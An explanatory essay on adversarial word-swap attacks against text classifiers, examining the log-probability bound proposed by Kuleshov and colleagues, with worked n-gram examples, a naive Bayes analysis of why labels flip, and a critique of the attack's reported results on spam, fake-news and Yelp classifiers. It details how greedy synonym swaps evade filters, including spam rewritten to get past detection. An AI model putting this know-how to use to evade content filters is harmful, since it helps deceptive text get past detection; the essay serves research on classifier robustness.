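# Language-model likelihood as a constraint on adversarial text

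## Adversarial edits to text and the probability a language model gives a sentence

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or real or fake news. An adversarial edit is a small change to the writing, usually a few word swaps, that makes the classifier give the wrong label even though a human reader would still label it correctly. The edited text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier the attacker wants to fool is called the target classifier.

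Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical example in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their classifier labelled a film review negative with 78% confidence. The review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. They replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The label changed to positive, with about 60% confidence, though few people would read the new version as positive. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show that changing a single letter is sometimes enough. They used a review that tells the reader to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched the label from negative to positive in BERT, a widely used language model they had adapted to classify film reviews.

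"Skip the films" also reads slightly oddly in a review of one film. An attacker who wants a message to get past people as well as software needs an automatic way to tell whether an edited text still reads naturally. One candidate is the probability that a language model gives the text. Attacks on image classifiers do not need such a test.

### Why images come with a distance and text does not

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier and y′ for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The standard definition makes x′ an adversarial example if

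f(x′) = y′ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Two common norms are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. With an ℓ∞ limit of 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to two steps, and a viewer is unlikely to notice.

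The norm therefore roughly measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Pixel values are also continuous, so the attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change raises the wrong label's score fastest, and follow it until the change reaches ε.

Words are discrete. Nothing lies 1% of the way from "film" to "films", so a classifier's score has no gradient with respect to a word. A reader can also see every change, as Alzantot and colleagues point out. Morris and colleagues likewise observe that two different strings of text are never truly indistinguishable. The number of changed letters is a poor guide to an edit's effect. Adding two letters turns "the water is safe" into "the water is unsafe", while replacing "big" with "large" changes most of the word but barely changes the meaning.

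Alzantot and colleagues reject the obvious workaround of converting each word into a list of numbers and treating the sentence like an image, because it still assumes that a reader will not notice when every word is replaced by a near neighbour.

### The general form of the search

Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, kept the shape of the image definition and replaced the norm with an open slot:

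f(x′) = y′ and c(x, x′) ≤ γ

Here c compares the two texts and returns a list of numbers, one for each similarity test the attacker cares about. Each number must stay within the matching limit in the list γ. If there is only one number and it is a norm, the definition reduces to the one for images. Among the texts that pass all the tests, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises some objective J(x′), such as the classifier's score for the wrong label. Without a gradient, the search usually consists of trying word swaps and keeping those that raise J. An attack may try thousands of swaps on one message, so the tests in c have to run quickly.

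Morris and colleagues express the same idea in yes-or-no terms, with a goal function that is true when the attack has succeeded and a set of constraints that must all be true as well. A numerical test becomes a constraint once someone picks a threshold. The goal can be one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). Both versions concern alterations to an existing text. They exclude attacks that append a distracting sentence, and inputs that look like noise to a person but still trigger a response.

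Other fields also need their own distance measures. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trace the popular norms to computer vision and point to credit fraud, where researchers devised a distance that accounts for which features matter and what human checkers do. In some fields, the right c can be defined exactly. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, applied the general form to DNA. They set the distance between two gene sequences to zero if the sequences differ only by swaps between triplets of DNA letters that code for the same amino acid, and to infinity otherwise.

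Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, doubt that any two words have exactly the same meaning. Even "water" and "H2O" differ, since "H2O" would look out of place in a hiking guide. For text, c is therefore always a collection of approximate tests with thresholds someone had to choose.

### What attackers ask of an edited text

Morris and colleagues sort the tests usually included in c into four kinds and illustrate them with the opening line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

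| Constraint | What it asks | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters or words change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

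Not every attacker needs to satisfy all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker has to keep the grammar intact, but someone sharing pirated PDFs doesn't have to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading them already know that someone has altered the file. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. An edit can also preserve the meaning of a passage but change its correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" in text meant for a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's. Published attacks generally aim to satisfy all or most of these constraints, though Morris and colleagues found that two prominent attacks often failed to.

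Likelihood is mainly a constraint on grammaticality. TextAttack, a Python library that collects attacks on text models, classes its language-model test as a grammaticality constraint, its cap on changed words as an overlap constraint, and its comparison of sentence vectors as a semantic constraint. In 2018, Kuleshov and colleagues suggested training the language model on the same messages as the classifier, so that its probabilities would also reflect how far a text "looks like" spam or a film review, which is close to non-suspicion. None of these papers relies on likelihood to preserve meaning.

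To find words with similar meanings, attackers mostly use word vectors, or embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, built so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The idea comes from linguists in the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words. The simplest vectors count neighbouring words. In a set of Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin use, "digital" appears near "data" 1,683 times and near "computer" 1,670 times, while "information" appears near them 3,982 and 3,325 times. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between these two vectors is about 2,830, mostly because "information" has higher counts throughout. Cosine similarity removes this effect by comparing only the vectors' directions. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, cos θ = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖), and ranges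 from −1 to 1. For "digital" and "information", it is 0.996. However, words with close vectors can differ in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" have close vectors because they fit the same gaps in the same sentences, as the lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) notes.

### How a language model scores a sentence

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it, and from these it can calculate the probability of a whole sentence. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) compares an ordinary sentence about three guys standing on a sidewalk with the same words in scrambled order. A language model can give the ordinary version a far higher probability, which makes likelihood attractive as a test of whether a sentence is well formed.

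The link between next words and whole sentences is the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. The rule is exact, but the later factors are hard to estimate because most long strings of words have never occurred before, and even the entire web is too small to supply counts for them.

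An n-gram model avoids this problem by using only the last few words of context. A bigram model uses the previous word and a trigram model uses the previous two, so the trigram model replaces each long factor with P(wₖ | wₖ₋₂ wₖ₋₁). To estimate this probability, one counts how often the three words occur in a row in some training text and divides by the count of the first two. For the last word of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully blue", a trigram model uses only "so beautifully" and ignores the earlier words, including "water" and "Pond".

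If a training text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers", an n-gram model based on raw counts gives the phrase, and any text containing it, a probability of zero. The standard solution is smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that occurred in the training text to sequences that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count before dividing, which can distort the estimates badly. In one small collection of restaurant queries, it cuts the probability of "food" after "chinese" from 0.52 to 0.052. Better methods exist, but almost all n-gram scores rely on some form of smoothing.

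Neural language models still use the chain rule, but they condition each word on much more of the preceding text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GPT-2, which computes each factor from all the preceding text, up to a window of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its tokens can spell out any string, so it can score unknown or misspelt words. The longer context helps it predict words. On a test where people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got about 53% right, against 19% for earlier language models. GPT-2 is small and old by 2026 standards, but it is still commonly used for this sort of scoring, and TextAttack includes it for that purpose.

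Multiplying many probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of a text is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Since probabilities never exceed 1, log-probabilities are never above zero. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by e, about 2.7, and a fall of 2 nats divides it by about 7.4. The tenfold cut that smoothing made to "chinese food" is a fall of 2.3 nats.

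A short sentence is easy to score by hand. The restaurant queries come from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. Jurafsky and Martin give bigram probabilities for 9,332 of its sentences. The middle column below shows the scores for "i want english food", and the right-hand column shows those for the same sentence with one word swapped. Each cell gives the probability followed by its natural logarithm.

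| Factor | "i want english food" | "i want chinese food" |
|---|---|---|
| "i" at the start of a sentence | 0.25 (−1.39) | 0.25 (−1.39) |
| "want" after "i" | 0.33 (−1.11) | 0.33 (−1.11) |
| the cuisine after "want" | 0.0011 (−6.81) | 0.0065 (−5.04) |
| "food" after the cuisine | 0.5 (−0.69) | 0.52 (−0.65) |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 (−0.39) | 0.68 (−0.39) |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 (−10.39) | 0.00019 (−8.57) |

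Longer texts have lower log-probabilities because they have more factors, so comparing texts of different lengths requires an average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The sentence about English food has five tokens, counting the end marker, so its perplexity is exp(10.39 / 5), or about 8. This means the model's uncertainty at each step is roughly that of a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Perplexity can also be used to compare models on the same text, but the comparison is fair only if their vocabularies are identical. On 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal, a model that ignores context had a perplexity of 962, a bigram model 170 and a trigram model 109.

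Replacing "english" with "chinese" changes the factors for the new word and the word after it. This raises the log-probability by 1.8 nats, which makes the sentence about six times as probable, and lowers the perplexity from 8 to about 5.6. Both sentences are grammatical, but they are requests for different food. The log-probability rises almost entirely because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often than English food, which Jurafsky and Martin suggest is a fact about culture rather than language.

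## The bound on the change in log-probability

Replacing "english" with "chinese" in the restaurant query raised its log-probability by 1.8 nats. To turn that calculation into a test, an attacker only has to decide how large a change to allow. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* proposed a simple rule in 2018. An edited text x′ passes if

|log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂

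Here x is the original text, P is a language model and γ₂ is a threshold in nats. The paper calls the rule a syntactic similarity constraint. In the general form of the search, c now returns both this change in log-probability and the distance between the averaged word vectors of the two texts, which has its own limit, γ₁.

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the same rule without logarithms is

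e^(−γ₂) < P(x′) / P(x) < e^(γ₂)

With γ₂ = 2, the edited text must be between 0.135 and 7.39 times as probable as the original. The swap in the restaurant query made it about six times as probable, which is within this range.

### Why the rule compares the edit with the original

The averaged word vectors cannot do this because they ignore word order. The scrambled version of the sentence about three guys on a sidewalk has the same average as the ordinary version, so the distance between them is zero and the scrambled version would pass any limit on that distance.

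The attack in the 2018 paper swaps words without reordering them, but the same weakness affects swaps. If two texts are equally long, replacing "great" with "large" moves the average by the same amount in "a great room" as in "a great idea", even though "a large idea" is odd English. A language model can score the two swaps differently because it conditions each word on its neighbours.

The authors also argue that if a review uses incorrect English, the edited review should be about as incorrect. Many real messages contain mistakes. One email in their spam examples thanks the reader for a loan request "which we recieved yesterday". A fixed minimum for log P(x′) could reject a sloppy email even if it was unedited, and it would reject most long texts, since every extra word lowers the log-probability. Subtracting log P(x) solves both problems. Taking the absolute value of the difference also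 rules out edits that make the text much more probable.

Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the bound in their spam experiments because the messages were so often malformed that they no longer found the language model useful, even though the relative test was meant to handle malformed originals.

### Training the language model on the classifier's data

Kuleshov and colleagues' suggestion to train P on the classifier's own messages makes sense because a language model closely reflects its training text. Jurafsky and Martin showed this by training one set of n-gram models on Shakespeare and another on 40 million words of the Wall Street Journal, and generating random sentences from each. Both sets produced English-like sentences, but the two outputs had no sentences and few short phrases in common. A model trained on one source would be nearly useless for predicting the other. Similarly, a model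 trained only on newspapers would have few or no examples of dialect forms that appear in some tweets, such as "den" for "then" or "finna" for "about to".

The subtraction in the rule cancels every factor that the edit leaves unchanged. The factors around the swapped word remain, so a poor match between the model and the text can still distort the difference. A newspaper model might score a swap from restaurant slang to business vocabulary as a large improvement, although the new word would look out of place in a restaurant review.

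The drawback of using the classifier's own data is that there may not be much of it. Shakespeare's complete works contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different word pairs and about 25 trillion triples, nearly all of which never occur. The fake-news dataset that Kuleshov and colleagues used had only about 5,300 training articles, so a trigram model trained on it will often have no count for a triple, and smoothing then supplies the probability. If neither the original phrase nor the edited one occurs in the training text, the difference between their scores may reflect the smoothing method more than English usage.

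The attacker should also avoid scoring texts that were in the language model's training data. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model gives such texts artificially high probabilities. In a trigram model, every three-word sequence in the original would have a count of at least one, but many in the edited version would have a count of zero, so edits would look worse than they are. Kuleshov and colleagues avoid this by training the model on each task's training set and attacking messages from the test set.

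An attacker may not have the classifier's training data. TextAttack provides a version of the attack that keeps the 2-nat limit but scores texts with GPT-2, which needs no training on that data. Different edits can then fall within the same limit, because the probabilities come from a different model.

### One swap under a trigram model

Suppose an attacker wants to change "great" in the sentence "we had a great meal here". Under a trigram model, "great" appears in three factors, once as the predicted word and twice as context for the two words after it. One swap can therefore change at most three factors, however long the text is. The rest cancel when the attacker subtracts log P(x) from the log-probability of the changed text, so the attacker doesn't need to compute them.

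The table compares two replacements. All the probabilities are invented for illustration, and each cell gives the probability followed by its natural logarithm.

| Factor | "great" | "terrific" | "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective after "had a" | 0.04 (−3.22) | 0.008 (−4.83) | 0.0008 (−7.13) |
| "meal" after "a" and the adjective | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.025 (−3.69) |
| "here" after the adjective and "meal" | 0.1 (−2.30) | 0.1 (−2.30) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
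| All three factors | 0.0002 (−8.52) | 0.00004 (−10.13) | 0.000001 (−13.82) |
| Change from the original | | −1.6 nats | −5.3 nats |
| Result at γ₂ = 2 | | passes | fails |

"Terrific" is a fifth as likely as "great" after "had a", but the words that follow are just as likely after either adjective. Replacing "great" with "terrific" therefore lowers the log-probability of the text by 1.6 nats.

"Large" is rarer still, and its first factor falls to a fiftieth of the original value, a loss of 3.9 nats. The other two factors are halved, a further loss of 0.7 nats each, so the sentence becomes 200 times less probable. The bound rejects this swap even though "We had a large meal here" is grammatical. The swap does change the meaning, but the bound rejects it only because the new phrase is less common.

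The calculation has the same form for GPT-2 but takes more work, because GPT-2's context is longer and a swap can change the factor for every later token in the window. Small changes in the factors far from the swapped word can add up.

### Several swaps share one budget

Most attacks need more than one swap. The search in the 2018 paper makes swaps one at a time, each time choosing the permitted swap that most improves its objective. It compares each candidate with the original x rather than the version from the previous step, so γ₂ limits the total change in log-probability from all the swaps in a text.

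If two swaps are at least three words apart, they share no factors in a trigram model, so their changes in log-probability add up. If two swaps like "great" to "terrific" each lower the log-probability by 1.6 nats, together they lower it by 3.2 nats. At γ₂ = 2, either swap would pass on its own, but the two together fail.

A gain in log-probability from one swap can offset a loss from another. Suppose one swap replaces a rare word with a common one and gains 1.5 nats, and another introduces an awkward word and loses 3.0. The total change is −1.5, so the edited text passes, although the second swap alone would have failed. The more common word elsewhere in the text doesn't make the awkward word any less awkward to a reader.

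The order of the swaps also matters, because the search must reject the 3-nat loss unless it has already made the 1.5-nat gain. The objective has no term for log-probability, so the search does not choose swaps to make room for later losses. It chooses those that most affect the classifier, and any room they leave is accidental.

The upper limit restricts this effect. If the swaps so far have changed the log-probability by s, the next one must change it by between −2 − s and 2 − s. Since s always stays between −2 and 2, no single swap can lose 4 nats or more, and the 5.3-nat swap to "large" would fail at any point in the search. With only a lower limit, a text that had already gained 10 nats could then lose almost 12 in one swap. Preventing this is arguably a better reason for the two-sided rule than the stated one, which is to keep incorrect texts incorrect.

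Given that goal, it is odd that the bound can reject an edit that corrects a mistake. Language models generally give correct phrases higher probabilities, which Jurafsky and Martin use to explain how a model can help a writer choose "has improved" over "has improve". Suppose a model gives the misspelling "recieved" a probability of 0.00001 in its context and "received" a probability of 0.01, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same. Correcting the spelling raises the log-probability by 6.9 nats, far above the limit, so the edit fails, even though the correct spelling would make few readers suspicious of an email. Some later attacks avoid the problem by testing only for a fall in probability.

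### Long texts get no larger budget

The bound applies to the whole text, so a 200-word review gets the same 2 nats as a 20-word one. Word swaps leave the number of words, n, unchanged, which makes it easy to convert the bound into a limit on perplexity per word. If D is the change in log-probability, then

perplexity of x′ / perplexity of x = e^(−D/n)

Lowering a text's log-probability by 2 nats raises its perplexity by about 10.5% if the text has 20 words, but by only 1% if it has 200. A fixed bound on the total change therefore allows less change per word in longer texts.

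However, the attacker usually needs more swaps in a longer text. Kuleshov and colleagues found that their attack replaced close to 10% of the words on average. In a 200-word review, this would mean about 20 swaps, and the average net loss would have to be less than 0.1 nats per swap for the text to pass. A single swap to "terrific" lowers the log-probability by 16 times that amount. A heavily edited long text can pass only if nearly all its swaps are neutral or if gains offset the losses, so the cancellation described above matters most in long texts.

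An alternative is to divide the change by n and limit the average per word. A limit of 0.1 nats per word allows the 20-word text its usual 2 nats and the 200-word text 20 nats, enough for 12 swaps like "terrific". But the attacker could use all 20 nats on one absurd word, making the text about 485 million times less probable while the average stayed within the limit. A limit on the whole text prevents this but leaves little room to edit long messages. Neither limit directly restricts how improbable any single word can be.

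### Why the label can flip while the probability stays the same

A classifier's training data contains examples of every class. The spam collection that Kuleshov and colleagues used has 50,199 spam emails and 25,220 legitimate ones. A language model trained on all of it measures how typical a message is of the whole collection, not of spam in particular. An edit can change which class a message resembles without making it less typical overall.

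To see why, it helps to imagine the data being produced in two steps, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe for a simple classifier called naive Bayes. One first picks a class y at random with probability P(y), and then picks the words with probability P(x | y), the probability of the text among texts of that class. With two classes, positive and negative, the total probability of a text is

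P(x) = P(pos) P(x | pos) + P(neg) P(x | neg)

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is positive:

P(pos | x) = P(pos) P(x | pos) / P(x)

The label thus depends on how much of the total comes from each class. The bound on log-probability limits only the total.

Naive Bayes makes the calculation easy because it ignores word order and multiplies one probability per word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it amounts to a separate unigram language model for each class. In their example, "I love this fun film" has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ among positive reviews and 1 × 10⁻⁹ among negative ones, mainly because "love" is 100 times as common in positive reviews. If the two classes are equally common, the positive class contributes 99.8% of the sentence's total probability.

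Suppose that "definitely" makes up 0.08% of the words in positive reviews and 0.02% in negative ones, and that these percentages are reversed for "certainly". Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that the rest of the review has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in each. All numbers in this example are invented. Replacing "definitely" with "certainly" then has the following effect.

| | With "definitely" | With "certainly" |
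|---|---|---|
| P(pos) P(x \| pos) | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| P(neg) P(x \| neg) | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Total, P(x) | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Probability that the review is positive | 80% | 20% |

The label flips and the log-probability does not change at all. Even a threshold very close to zero would accept this edit.

Confident classifications can flip too. Suppose a review contains "definitely" twice and the rest of it favours the positive class by nine to one. The original is then 99.3% likely to be positive. Replacing both occurrences lowers this to 36%. The total probability falls by a factor of 5.8, or 1.76 nats, so the edit still passes at γ₂ = 2.

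A trigram model would probably show an even smaller change. It pools the counts from all the reviews and predicts each word from only the two before it, rather than adding up the two classes' probabilities for the whole text. In the pooled data, "definitely" and "certainly" each make up 0.05% of the words. Unless the two preceding words favour one of them, the model gives both about the same probability, and the attacker can make any number of these swaps with almost no change in the text's log-probability.

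The bound rules out one way of flipping the label, which is to fill a negative review with words that are very rare in both classes but rarest in negative reviews. The text would become gibberish and its total probability would be tiny, but the positive class could still contribute most of it. Suppose a review is 99.9% likely to be negative, so the positive class contributes 0.1% of the total probability. If the log-probability falls by 2 nats, the total drops to 13.5% of its old value. For the positive class to contribute half of that, its contribution must rise to 6.8% of the old total, about 68 times what it was. The attacker therefore has to find words that make the text much more typical of positive reviews. This calculation is exact only for a classifier that applies Bayes' rule to the same probabilities. A neural network's output may also change for reasons unrelated to word frequencies.

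Pairs like "definitely" and "certainly" are easy to find in a large vocabulary. Kuleshov and colleagues show that some will arise by chance even if every word is really equally common in both classes. Take a word that should appear about 50 times in each class. The logarithm of the ratio between its two observed frequencies roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. Among V such words, the expected number whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold t is

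V × (1 − Φ(t/σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 10,000 words and t = 0.4, the result is about 230 words that look at least 1.5 times as common in positive reviews purely by accident. Naive Bayes adds each word's log-ratio directly to its score, so it treats these accidents as evidence. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that training has a similar effect.

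Other differences between the classes are real. "Awfully" appears in both "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad", so its frequency in each class depends on which use is more common there. The same authors suggest that spam may mention dogs more often than cats, for unknown reasons. An attacker can use these differences as easily as the accidental ones.

One could train a separate language model for each class and require the change in log-probability to stay below γ₂ in both. The log-odds between the classes would then change by less than 2γ₂, or 4 nats at the usual setting, so a classifier based on those models would give a strongly classified text the same label as before. This would defeat the purpose of the attack, which is to change the label.

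Swapping "good" for "bad" can also leave the total probability almost unchanged while moving the text from one class to the other. A human reader would then change the label too, so the edit would no longer be adversarial. The bound cannot distinguish this swap from replacing "definitely" with "certainly", so the attacker needs another test to check that the edit preserves the meaning.

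## The attack of Kuleshov and colleagues and what it found

The attack in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* tries to preserve the text's meaning by considering only replacements that should mean the same as the original word. It takes them from counter-fitted vectors, word vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted in 2016 using lists of synonyms and antonyms so that a word's nearest neighbours tend to be its synonyms.

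The neighbours vary in quality. The paper lists "yummy", "scrumptious", "appetizing", "tasty" and "delectable" for "delicious", and "inclement", "mala", "naughty", "rotten" and "amiss" for "bad". "Inclement" describes weather and "mala" is Spanish. A language model should give "inclement service" a low probability, so the bound can exclude some of the neighbours that do not fit.

Kuleshov and colleagues submitted the paper anonymously to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. The conference rejected it, according to Saied Alshahrani, a doctoral student who wrote about the paper for a course in 2022. In 2021 they released a revised version, which extended the attack to genes and graphs and changed some settings for text.

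### How the search works

The search starts from the original text and repeats four steps:

1. For each word in the text, list its N nearest neighbours.
2. Try each neighbour in place of its word, and discard every version of the text that breaks a constraint.
3. Among the versions that remain, keep the one that most improves the objective, such as the classifier's score for the wrong label.
4. Stop if that score has reached a target τ, if half the words have changed, or if no version passed step 2. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

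Programmers call this a greedy search because it takes the best single swap each round without looking ahead. In a 100-word review with 15 neighbours per word, each round produces up to 1,500 candidate texts, so ten swaps could require scoring 15,000. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, not access to its internal workings.

One of the sample texts is a Yelp review of an all-you-can-eat chicken wing night, which a classifier labeled positive with 81% confidence. The reviewer wrote that they would "definitely" go again, "just" not every "wednesday". The search replaced these words with "certainly", "simply" and "friday" and changed a few others, and the classifier then labeled the review negative with 100% confidence.

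### The settings in the two versions

| Setting | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Target score τ | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Neighbours per word, N | 15 | 20 |
| Replacement must have the same part of speech | not mentioned | yes |
| Limit on the distance between averaged word vectors, γ₁ | 0.2 | no value given |
| Limit on the change in log-probability, γ₂ | 2 nats, none for spam | 2 nats, none for spam |
| Largest share of words changed, δ | half | half |
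| Language model | trigram, trained on each task | trigram, trained on each task |

The 2021 version describes its method as a beam search, which keeps the best b candidate texts after each round instead of only one. But for text the authors set b to 1, which makes it the same greedy search. Wider beams took longer and did not noticeably improve the texts. The authors expect wider beams to be more useful where the bound must be very strict, as in legal documents or financial news.

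In both versions, the authors chose the settings to get a reasonable trade-off between attack strength and the coherence of the texts, and in the 2018 version they specify that they did so by hand. Looser limits would presumably have fooled the classifiers more often but produced worse writing.

It is unclear how far the limit on averaged vectors affected the results in either paper. The 2018 paper describes step 2 as checking all the constraints, but its pseudo-code checks only the bound on log-probability. The 2021 pseudo-code checks all of them, but the paper gives no value for γ₁ and describes the word vectors mainly as a source of candidates. The 2021 pseudo-code also looks up neighbours of the words in the current text rather than the original. Unless the actual program prevents this, a word could change twice and end up as a neighbour of a neighbour of the original word.

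Kuleshov and colleagues do not name the smoothing method for the trigram model, though the choice matters for a training set as small as the fake-news one. They also do not report how many swaps the bound rejected or how close the finished texts came to the 2-nat limit, so readers cannot tell from the papers how often the bound affected the outcome. Alshahrani links to public code for the attack, which may settle some of these points.

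### How often the attack succeeded

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the attack on spam filtering, fake-news detection, and classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The Yelp dataset is by far the largest, with 560,000 training reviews.

Kuleshov and colleagues attacked naive Bayes and three neural networks. One network is an LSTM, which processes the words in order and stores information about earlier ones. Another is a word-level convolutional network (CNN), which detects informative patterns in windows of three words. The third, a character-level CNN, is deeper and takes letters as input instead of words. All four models are small by current standards.

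The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly in the 2018 paper. "Random" means that the program picked a permitted swap at random in step 3 instead of the most damaging one. The authors did not test the character-level CNN on spam.

| Task | Text | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Clean | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.7 | |
| | Random | 97.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | |
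| | Adversarial | 15.1 | 39.8 | 64.5 | |
| Yelp | Clean | 87.9 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| | Random | 86.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| | Adversarial | 9.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| Fake news | Clean | 91.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| | Random | 84.0 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| | Adversarial | 9.0 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 11.0 |

Random swaps did little harm. Apart from naive Bayes on fake news, which lost 7 points, no classifier lost more than 3. Most replacements therefore had little effect on the classifiers, and the real attack did its damage by searching for the few that had a large effect. Kuleshov and colleagues do not say how many words the random version changed. If it used the same stopping rule as the real attack, it would often have changed more words, because random swaps rarely push the score to the target.

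The attack's success varied widely. Kuleshov and colleagues' main claim is that it can turn up to 90% of texts into adversarial examples, which fits the results for naive Bayes on Yelp and fake news and for the character-level CNN on fake news. The word-level CNN still labelled 71% of the altered news articles correctly. They write in the abstract that linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, are less affected than neural networks, but naive Bayes had the lowest adversarial accuracy on all three tasks, and later in the paper they say that the attack affects linear models more.

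All eight adversarial figures for Yelp and fake news are whole percentages, which would be unlikely if Kuleshov and colleagues had attacked all 38,000 test reviews. This suggests they used samples of around 100 texts. With samples that small, differences of 5 or even 10 points between classifiers could be chance.

The 2021 paper gives new figures for Yelp and most of the fake-news results:

| Task | Text | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
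|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Clean | 88.0 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| | Adversarial | 44.5 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 49.8 |
| Fake news | Clean | 90.7 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| | Adversarial | 51.0 | 30.0 | 79.6 | 11.0 |

The spam figures, all the random figures and the character-level CNN's fake-news figures are identical to those from 2018. The authors presumably carried them over, so these figures do not show how the new settings perform.

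The largest change is in naive Bayes, whose accuracy under attack rose from 9% to 44.5% on Yelp and from 9% to 51% on fake news. The part-of-speech rule is the only change the authors describe that makes the attack harder. A longer list of neighbours gives the search more options, and a higher target score only makes it continue after the label has flipped. The rule may therefore have removed many of the swaps that worked against naive Bayes, although the authors didn't test this and a different γ₁ could have had a similar effect.

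In its comparison of search methods, the 2021 paper reports that the attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy on Yelp to 5.9%. That is hard to reconcile with the main results, which give 33.2% for the same classifier and task. The authors don't explain the difference.

An attacker who cannot query the target classifier might alter text to fool a different classifier and hope that it also fools the target. In 2018, Yelp reviews altered to fool the LSTM reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes to 67%, the word-level CNN to 64% and the character-level CNN to 83%. In 2021, the same test gave accuracies of 81%, 85% and 91%, only four to nine points below each classifier's accuracy on clean reviews. Under the later settings, the attack therefore depended heavily on being able to query the target.

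### Why the authors switched off the bound for spam

For spam, the authors set γ₂ to infinity. In both versions of the paper, they justified this by citing the malformed messages, but in 2018 they concluded that the language model was "no longer useful", and in 2021 that the constraint was "no longer necessary".

If the language model isn't useful, it can't separate good edits from bad ones, and the attacker loses a tool that the text may still need. If the constraint isn't necessary, the attacker can drop it because readers of spam will overlook a few more errors. Kuleshov and colleagues report no spam results with the constraint on, so they provide no direct evidence for either claim.

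The sample texts make the 2021 claim hard to accept. One is a mortgage offer that already contained the misspelling "refinaance" before the attack. The attack changed "dear homeowner" to "pricey landowner", evidently because "dear" can also mean expensive. It also changed "best rate" to "best cadence", and an approval that "is waiting" to a ratification that "is expecting". A recipient could understand the original offer despite its sloppiness, but few people would understand the edited version, so a spammer would gain little by getting it past a filter. "Dear homeowner" is probably common in mortgage spam and "pricey landowner" very rare, so even a poor language model might have caught that swap.

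In another sample, a fake job offer, the attack replaced dozens of words, including changing "orders given by the company" to "commandments given by the enterprise". The classifier still assigned the message a 68% probability of being spam.

In the 2018 results, all three classifiers that the authors tested on spam kept a higher accuracy under attack there than on Yelp, even though the bound was removed for spam and in force for Yelp. The authors suggest that this is because spam is easier to classify.

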